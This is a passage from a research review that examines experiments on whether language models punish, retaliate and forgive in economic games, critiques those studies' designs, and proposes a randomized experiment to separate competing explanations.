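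Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have emotion-like states that guide their choices, and that the link between emotion and punishment is not merely inherited from training text. But the experiment doesn't rule out inheritance. Human writing often connects outrage with punishment, so a model that has just reported feeling terrible is continuing a text in which punishment is likely to come next. The result also means the high punishment rates above, which come from the version with ratings, probably overstate how much these models punish when nobody asks how they feel.

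Other evidence also suggests that models have learned an exaggerated picture of punishment. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), six models predicted how people would react to violations of social norms in 450 scenarios. The models too often predicted that observers would impose sanctions when human annotators expected them to do nothing, and they agreed less with the annotators as the social distance between the people involved increased. We would expect this if human writing exaggerates how readily bystanders punish. But a model could predict that other people will punish without doing so itself.

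### Models as victims

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested models as victims and as bystanders. As a victim, a model had given up 50 points so that its partner would receive 100, and the partner had given nothing. As a bystander, it saw one player gain 30 points by taking from another, who lost 50. In either role, the model could give up 6 points to make the offender lose 30. The models also stated the lowest offer they would accept in an ultimatum game over 100 points. Each model played each game 100 times.

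| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander | Average lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% | 10 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4% | 59% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74% | 81% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79% | 100% | 22 |

GPT-4o almost always punished on behalf of others and seldom on its own behalf, whereas the people in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments punished more when they were the victims. However, GPT-4o's two games differed in the offence as well as the role. When GPT-4o was a bystander, one player took another's points, and the fine removed exactly what the taker had gained. When GPT-4o was the victim, its partner had only failed to be generous, and the fine left the partner with 70 of the 100 points he had received. GPT-4o may have been responding to the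 difference between taking and not giving, rather than to whether the loss was its own.

The ratio of points removed to points given up doesn't explain the pattern either. Gemini 2.0 Flash always punished when each point it gave up removed 5. Yet it would usually accept an ultimatum offer of 10, although rejecting that offer would have removed 9 points for each one it gave up. The ultimatum prompt asked for a minimum acceptable offer and described no offence, which may have made the game look like bargaining rather than a case of wrongdoing.

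### Does reasoning make models less punitive?

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning makes models more self-interested, so that they cooperate less and enforce norms less, but their results on punishment only partly support this. In the OpenAI and Gemini pairs, the reasoning model punished less both as a victim and as a bystander. In the DeepSeek pair and in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning reduced punishment by victims but increased it by bystanders, and it made the models demand more in the ultimatum game. Claude is the most informative case because Li and Shirado tested the same model with extended thinking on and off. The other pairs are separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning.

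Reasoning models retaliated less as victims, and this was the only consistent result. Less retaliation fits the textbook analysis of a one-time game, but the models were told only that future interaction was uncertain. A model that reasoned carefully about deterrence might have treated that uncertainty as a reason to retaliate.

In Liu's experiment, reasoning models responded more to the price of punishing than the other models did. But they punished slight unfairness far more often than people did, and in Li and Shirado's bystander game R1 punished every time. So reasoning seems to make models weigh the price more, but it doesn't reliably make them lenient at any particular price.

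### Rewards instead of punishment

Most of these games let a model only punish or do nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also let models reward each other. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy chose to join either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens. Each token they spent could take 3 tokens from another member or give that member 1.

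In the human experiment that inspired this game, people punished 1.66 times for each reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished. The ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, 0.60 for o1-mini and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was about 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Llama's groups still contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than the human average of 18.3.

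Piedrahita and colleagues say the preference for rewards raises doubts about whether models understand deterrence. The preference may also reflect a sensible concern for the group's earnings, because a reward moves a token from one member to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens. The models without built-in reasoning also had little free-riding to punish, since no copy of them ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

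The reasoning models' higher ratios might seem to contradict Li and Shirado, but a ratio of punishments to rewards also rises when a group stops rewarding. Some reasoning models also had more to punish. In o1-mini's groups, 69 percent of contributions were 5 tokens or less. These figures therefore can't show whether reasoning makes a model harsher toward the same offence. (The result for o3-mini at its highest setting also comes from a single run.)

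Models seem reluctant to choose personal punishment when they write the rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their society should have. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation would impose, and never proposed that agents pay to punish each other. Assistant training could produce this preference if it makes official penalties seem more acceptable than private retaliation.

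### Punishing the wrong players

The option to punish raised contributions sharply in Fehr and Gächter's experiments with people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar game with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 language model. Four agents played ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. The table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, and how the option to punish changed contributions in the last round.

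| Model size (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment per token contributed | Change in last-round contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | −2.20 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 0.41 | −2.18 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.51 |

Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. This targeting doesn't explain the largest fall in contributions, which came at 3 billion parameters, where the amount an agent gave made no difference to how much it was punished. Only the largest model, at 32 billion parameters, clearly punished low contributors more, and contributions still didn't rise.

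Human free-riders sometimes punish high contributors in revenge, since high contributors are the ones who probably punished them. Teo found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, and infers that the models were not retaliating. But the punishment prompts that Teo prints list only the current round's contributions and don't mention earlier punishment, so the models may not have known they had been punished.

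Revenge can't explain all of the targeting. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had punished the models. The model with 7 billion punished low contributors in that round but high contributors over the whole game. Small models may just be assigning large punishments to large contributions, as if they were awarding marks. Teo warns that the targeting changed considerably with the wording of the prompt and that the finding needs replication.

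### Punishing too much

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the same kind of game with a wider range of models, all free to download and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. For the median model, agents bought punishment in 97 percent of runs. The option to punish reduced last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the amount an agent could contribute. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger drops in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models.

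Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of models respond to punishment in the opposite way to groups of people. The correlation alone can't establish that, because falling contributions could provoke punishment as well as result from it. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions didn't change. But when punishment wasn't available, every Qwen3-8B agent gave everything and every Qwen3-14B agent gave exactly half. If they did the same when it was available, no agent stood out as a free-rider, so it isn't surprising that none of them punished.

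Most of the models also had less to gain from punishment than people do. Without it, human contributions fall to about 15 percent of the endowment by the last round, while most of the models in Bin Tareaf's study were still contributing half or more. Punishment helps human groups largely by preventing this decline, which didn't occur in many of the model groups.

Punishment can help models too when contributions collapse without it. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a run without punishment in which contributions fell from 46 percent to zero over five rounds. In a run with punishment, they rose from 49 to 56 percent and stayed there, although the agents punished only at the start. This looks like deterrence by threat, but the evidence is only one run with each set of rules.

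The amount of punishment may matter as much as its target. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes earlier work in which Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than when they couldn't punish, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. These losses resemble those of Dreber's human punishers. The paper also describes an experiment in which agents were prompted to be very bold and vengeful. In two of the ten runs, cheating was almost universal, and other agents punished those who punished the cheats.

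### Why the results conflict

Retaliation rates differ widely between models. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o retaliated 13 percent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash retaliated every time. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model predicted its cooperation rate better than the model's size, generation or use of reasoning did. Cooperation differs from punishment, but a company's training choices could plausibly affect both.

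The game and prompt can matter just as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 percent of the time in Li and Shirado's single prisoner's dilemma and 8 percent of the time in Affonso's repeated games. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two options in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. A punishment rate from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a general disposition, and a difference between public and private versions of a game means little unless it persists when the wording and option order change.

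Even when a model clearly rejects an offer, it may not be punishing the proposer. Bin Tareaf gave responders in an ultimatum game a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In a second version, a responder who rejected an offer got 40 points instead of nothing, so it was profitable to reject any offer below 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary version, so unfairness can't have been their reason. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, so its acceptance wasn't forgiveness.

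When rejection paid 40, only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, rejected offers up to 37 and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was also the only one trained for reasoning, which fits Liu's finding that reasoning models are more sensitive to price. To test whether a model punishes, experimenters should therefore vary both the price and the offence, and check that the model spares players who have done nothing wrong. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, and cooperation can change quickly between generations. In Affonso's games, cooperation rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50 percent to 1.5 percent in OpenAI's smaller models.

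## Whether language models respond to audience, repetition and acknowledgment

Researchers have tested all three cues on language models, but few of the experiments measured punishment. Most used the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting back is only weak evidence of retaliation.

### Punishing in front of a future partner

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) reran Jordan and colleagues' trust-signaling game with agents based on GPT-4o instead of people. Each agent saw a player keep all of the $10 he could have shared, and could pay $2 to take $6 from him. Some agents were told that their next partner would learn of the decision, and others that it would stay private. When the decision was public, 64.8 percent of agents punished the player, compared with 48.9 percent when it was private.

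In Kurzban's research, human bystanders also punished more often when someone would know. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference between their conditions to concern for reputation, and the punishment that still occurred in private to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. They present the result as a prediction about people but did not test it on human participants.

Cross and colleagues gave these GPT-4o agents characters because agents without them always punished, so an audience could not have increased punishment. The researchers assigned each agent a background and a personality, and asked it how it weighed fairness against its own payoff. They also added a step in which the agent considered what kind of person its partner was and how the partner might respond. With this step, agents sent punishers 50 percent of their money and non-punishers 41 percent, whereas without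 it they trusted punishers no more than anyone else.

The researchers chose their design because it made agents pay attention to reputation, so the audience effect they later found is weak evidence of what GPT-4o does when nobody prompts it to think about its partner's opinion.

The agents don't seem to have calculated that punishing in public would pay. If the partner also had $10 to send, a punisher received about $2.70 more than a non-punisher after the money was tripled. The punisher returned more than half of that and kept about $1.20, less than the $2 spent on punishing. The agents couldn't have known this in advance, but they seem more likely to have learned the pattern from human behavior than to have worked it out from payoffs.

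As in the human version, the punisher could not retaliate against this audience, so the experiment tests whether models punish to seem trustworthy but not whether they do it to seem dangerous.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also varied publicity, but measured cooperation. Five small open models played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against strangers with reputation scores between −5 and 5. Half the time, the researchers told the model that its move would go on a public record for future opponents to see, and otherwise promised it anonymity. Publicity raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in the three reasoning models and by 3.9 points in the two ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

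In this game, a player's reputation score rose by a point for each act of cooperation and fell by a point for each defection, even a defection against someone who had mistreated others. Retaliating in public would therefore have lowered a model's score, whereas punishing a refusal in dos Santos's donation game raised the punisher's score. The result shows that the models were somewhat sensitive to being observed, but it does not show whether an audience makes models retaliate more.

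### When the game is likely to end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. The table shows how often two models cooperated, given what happened in the previous round.

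| Model | Chance of ending after each round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 95.8 |
| | 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 96.4 |
| | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 83.7 |
| | 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 81.0 |
| | 75% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini became less forgiving as the end grew more likely, while GPT-4o-mini became more forgiving. The evidence for the second trend is very weak, because the researchers ran each tournament only once and GPT-4o-mini's figure for the shortest matches seems to rest on six cases. The model retaliated in five of them, which doesn't fit the researchers' description of its play in those matches as unconditional cooperation.

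The last column is a better measure of retaliation, because a model that defects against everyone isn't retaliating. By this measure, neither model's retaliation changed much when the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 percent. At 75 percent, Gemini's overall cooperation fell to 2.2 percent, so its retaliation could no longer be distinguished from general defection.

That change makes sense given the payoffs. In this game, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, mutual defection earns 1, and a lone defector earns 5. Against a partner who never forgives, a player who always cooperates can expect 30 points if each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, and one who always defects can expect 14. At 25 percent, the totals are 12 and 8. At 75 percent, they are 4 and 5.3, so defecting is better. Gemini apparently used the expected length of the game to decide whether to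 cooperate, but not how strongly to retaliate.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment, first run on people, that tested how the prospect of future rounds affects cooperation. As the chance of another round rose from zero to 50 and then 75 percent, human cooperation rose from 9 to 27 and then 38 percent. Cooperation averaged across six models was 33, 38 and 38 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to the mention of future rounds but not to how likely those rounds are.

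The models varied widely around the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated almost every time, whatever the chance of another round, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than 10 percent of the time at every setting. Two descriptions of the same single-round game also produced different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5 percent of the time when it read that the game would last one round, and every time when it read that the game would continue with a probability of zero.

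Newer models distinguish single games from repeated ones more clearly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. In single games, all but the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7 in single games and 59 when they played the same partner repeatedly.

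Changing the chance of another round between 70 and 90 percent made no difference to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models may still have taken future rounds into account. With the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues used, cooperating with an unforgiving partner is the better strategy whenever that chance is above 50 percent, so a player who calculated correctly could cooperate at every setting. A better test would include chances both below and above 50 percent.

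When partners changed every round but could see each other's records, the average fell to between 23 and 32, depending on how much of the record the models saw. Here cooperation was slightly higher when fewer rounds lay ahead, the opposite of what we would expect if the models were weighing future benefits. The models seem to understand that a returning partner can retaliate, but to take less account of strangers' ability to punish them for their record.

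### Reminders and long memories

Qwen3-8B, one of the models in *SODE*, overlooked the future in its written reasoning about a 30-round game. It reasoned that if the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is always better. This is correct for a single round, but in a repeated game defecting can also change what the opponent does later.

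Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the move with the best immediate payoff "may not necessarily lead to the highest total score". The difference between Qwen's cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Qwen still cooperated about 90 points less often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The reminder mainly made Qwen cooperate more steadily with generous opponents, rather than retaliate more. It did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to cooperate even more after a betrayal.

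A shared future also matters less if the players can't remember the past. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play copies of themselves in four games. After each round there was a 99 percent chance of another, up to a limit of 500. The number of past rounds the models could see varied from none to 80. Models that saw none mostly defected, and seeing two usually made them much more cooperative. But longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21 percent when it could see 80.

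The researchers also kept the prompts equally long but replaced the visible history with an invented record of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the earlier drop came from the record's contents and not from its length alone. An old defection stayed in the prompt and led to new ones, which were added to the record.

This is a poor way to deter. A threat never to forgive may prevent a first offence, but after an offence, even an accidental one, the offender gains nothing by reforming. The models did better when their reasoning was forward-looking. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of such reasoning from one game, its cooperation with 80 rounds in view rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. However, nearly all of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may also have simply learned to cooperate.

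### After an apology

The best evidence on acknowledgment comes from more recent models. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of the same model how a round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologize, was shown the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move. In another experiment, a copy that apologized could also compensate the other copy by taking on some of its penalty points.

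The table covers cases in which one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologized. The victim had received 10 penalty points and the offender none. Average compensation ranged from 3.5 to 5 points, depending on the model.

| Model | Apology only: offender then cooperated | Apology only: victim then cooperated | With compensation: offender then cooperated | With compensation: victim then cooperated |
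|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 36% | 43% (6 of 14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% (29 of 29) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 100% | 100% (8 of 8) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 60% | 3% (1 of 30) |

Gemini's offenders almost always cooperated after apologizing, yet more than half of their victims defected against them. Claude's apologies were less reliable, but its victims accepted them more often. This suggests that victims did not care only about how the offender would behave next, since they would then have cooperated most with the offenders whose apologies were most reliable.

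The two halves of the table are hard to compare because they come from separate experiments. In most trials with apologies only, the researchers also described an earlier round and who had apologized after it, which they never did in the experiment with compensation. It is fairer to compare cases within the compensation experiment, where Gemini's victims cooperated in all eight cases with compensation but in only four of 22 with an apology alone. Claude's results went the other way. Both copies cooperated in three of 14 cases with compensation and nine of 16 without it.

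These results don't show that apologies or compensation caused the victims to cooperate, because the offenders chose whether to offer them. Claude's victims cooperated 76 percent of the time after a plain apology and 46 percent of the time without one. But Claude apologized about 70 percent of the time when it read that both copies had apologized after the earlier round, and 23 percent when it read that only it had apologized. A victim who also read that both had apologized might have cooperated even without a new apology. The offender and victim were copies of the same model, so any detail of the prompt that made one conciliatory could easily have made the other conciliatory too.

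GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized after nearly every defection, so defections with and without an apology can't be compared for these models. To measure an apology's effect, Ufeoshi and colleagues would have had to randomly assign which offenders apologized and what they wrote.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to this, because Chen wrote the events instead of letting the models choose them. Agents from 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models lived in small simulated societies and divided points with members of their own and other groups. When members of an agent's own group persecuted it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the breach better than an apology or restitution from the offenders.

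This fits deterrence, since a victim has more reason to feel safe if the whole group condemns the offence than if the offenders apologise. Chen's explanation is instead that the agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, and a reprimand showed them that the group disapproved of mistreating its members. Either way, the victim's response depended on what others thought of the offence as well as on what the offender said. Agents also withheld points only from the offender, not from the rest of the offender's group, whereas human avengers sometimes attack an offender's friends.

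### Why a defection may not be retaliation

Models may defect back only to avoid another loss, and the reasons they gave in *CoopEval* suggest that this caution is common. When partners changed every round, the models defected between 80 and 100 percent of the time against someone who had defected in the previous round. Their stated reasons did not include reciprocity or anything else that pointed to revenge, and 58 percent of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended. However, stated reasons are an imperfect guide to what drives a model's choice.

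Models also sometimes confuse the two moves. In *From Apology to Action*, Option A was defection and Option B was cooperation, but Claude Opus 4.8 several times proposed that both copies "cooperate" by choosing Option A. Some recorded defections may therefore have been attempts to make peace rather than retaliation.

Prompts can also suggest the answer. Telling a model that future partners will see its decision implies that this should matter. The reminder in *SODE* is more direct, warning the model against the reasoning that had led it to defect. Experiments on people have the same weakness, but people are also in a room with others, while a model has only the prompt.

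The experiment may also be in a model's training data. The human trust-signaling study appeared in 2016, years before GPT-4o, so a model that reproduces its results may have learned either how people behave or what the study found. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their unusual mix of opponents made memorized answers useless. Their argument is convincing about which strategy would win, but a model could still have memorized the general lesson that defecting is advantageous near the end of a game. And if a prompt looks like a test of fairness, a model may behave as its assistant training rewards, regardless of what it would do elsewhere.

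The largest problem is that results can depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximizing character to GPT-5.2 in different formats, such as a paragraph of prose or a table. Changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by as much as 76 percentage points, but the same change moved another model's cooperation by 1 point.

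The audience effect in Cross and colleagues' experiment was 16 points, and it appeared only in agents with assigned characters. Writing those characters differently might have made the effect much larger or removed it. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should claim no more than their tests of alternative designs support, and must run these tests separately for each model.

In Chen's experiments, when agents divided points between two others and could keep none, a bare group label produced about 6 points of favoritism out of 10 in the median model among those that showed a clear effect. When agents could keep the points for themselves, this fell to about 2. Models may likewise punish freely when they lose nothing by it and stop when they would have to give something up. Favoritism based on shared history persisted across all four wordings in the nine stronger models, but a plain-prose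 version eliminated it in GPT-4.1 mini.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Most of these problems have the same solution, which is to measure punishment directly and randomize every cue. The theft game that Claessens and colleagues used would work well, with the model as the victim. Paying to punish doesn't recover the loss or block the next theft, so it can protect the model only by changing what someone expects. The researchers would randomly vary four things:

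- whether the thief finds out that the model punished him;
- whether nobody sees the punishment, or an observer who could steal from the model next sees it, or one who could not;
- whether the thief will have further chances to steal from the model, and will remember what happened;
- whether the thief says nothing after the theft, admits that it was wrong, or insists that it was justified.

The thief has to reply before the model decides whether to punish him. If he replied afterward, the researchers couldn't combine his reply with hidden punishment, because a thief who doesn't know he was punished can't acknowledge it.

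The four cues make 36 combinations. The explanations differ mostly in how the cues should combine, and less in whether each should have an effect on its own.

| Comparison | If the model calculates future payoffs | If it imitates human stories | If it follows a fixed rule of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief finds out, rather than not | More punishment, but only if he will return | More punishment, even if he is leaving | No difference |
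| The observer could steal next, rather than being harmless | More punishment | Little difference, since any witness will do | No difference |
| The thief will return, rather than leave | More punishment if he finds out about it | Depends on the kind of story | No difference |
| The thief admits he was wrong | Less punishment if he will return and seems likely to change | Less punishment, even if he is leaving | No difference |

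The number of points the model must give up to punish should also vary, for example between 0, 5, 10 and 20. This would show how much each cue changes the number of points it will give up. If it punishes half the time at 5 points when nobody is watching, and half the time at 10 points when a possible thief is watching, the observer's effect is worth 5 points. The points should come from a budget that the model needs for a scored task, so that spending them has consequences within the experiment.

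Two control conditions would show whether the model is punishing the theft. In the first, the other player takes nothing. In the second, a computer decides whether to steal, as in one of Claessens's versions. A model that still pays to destroy the other player's points in these conditions is reacting to the option to punish or to that player's wealth.

If the model punishes around half the time, detecting a 10-percentage-point effect of a cue with two settings would take about 800 runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in that effect between two situations would take about 3,200. Language models can easily be run that many times, but repeating one prompt only gives a precise measurement for that prompt. The researchers would need perhaps 20 versions of the scenario, such as a broken agreement between suppliers or a software agent that uses up another's computing budget. They should also vary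 the format and the order of the options, and count each version as a single observation when judging whether a result is general.

Researchers could check for recall and suspicion by asking a separate copy of the model what each version is testing, then seeing whether the results change in the versions where it guesses correctly. They could also ask questions to establish whether the model understands what each option does.

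The most informative case is a thief who is leaving for good, with no witnesses. A model that calculates future payoffs has no reason to spend anything on punishing him, whether or not he finds out. If a model still spends more on punishment when he will find out, across most versions of the scenario, it has probably learned from human writing that offenders should know they have been punished.
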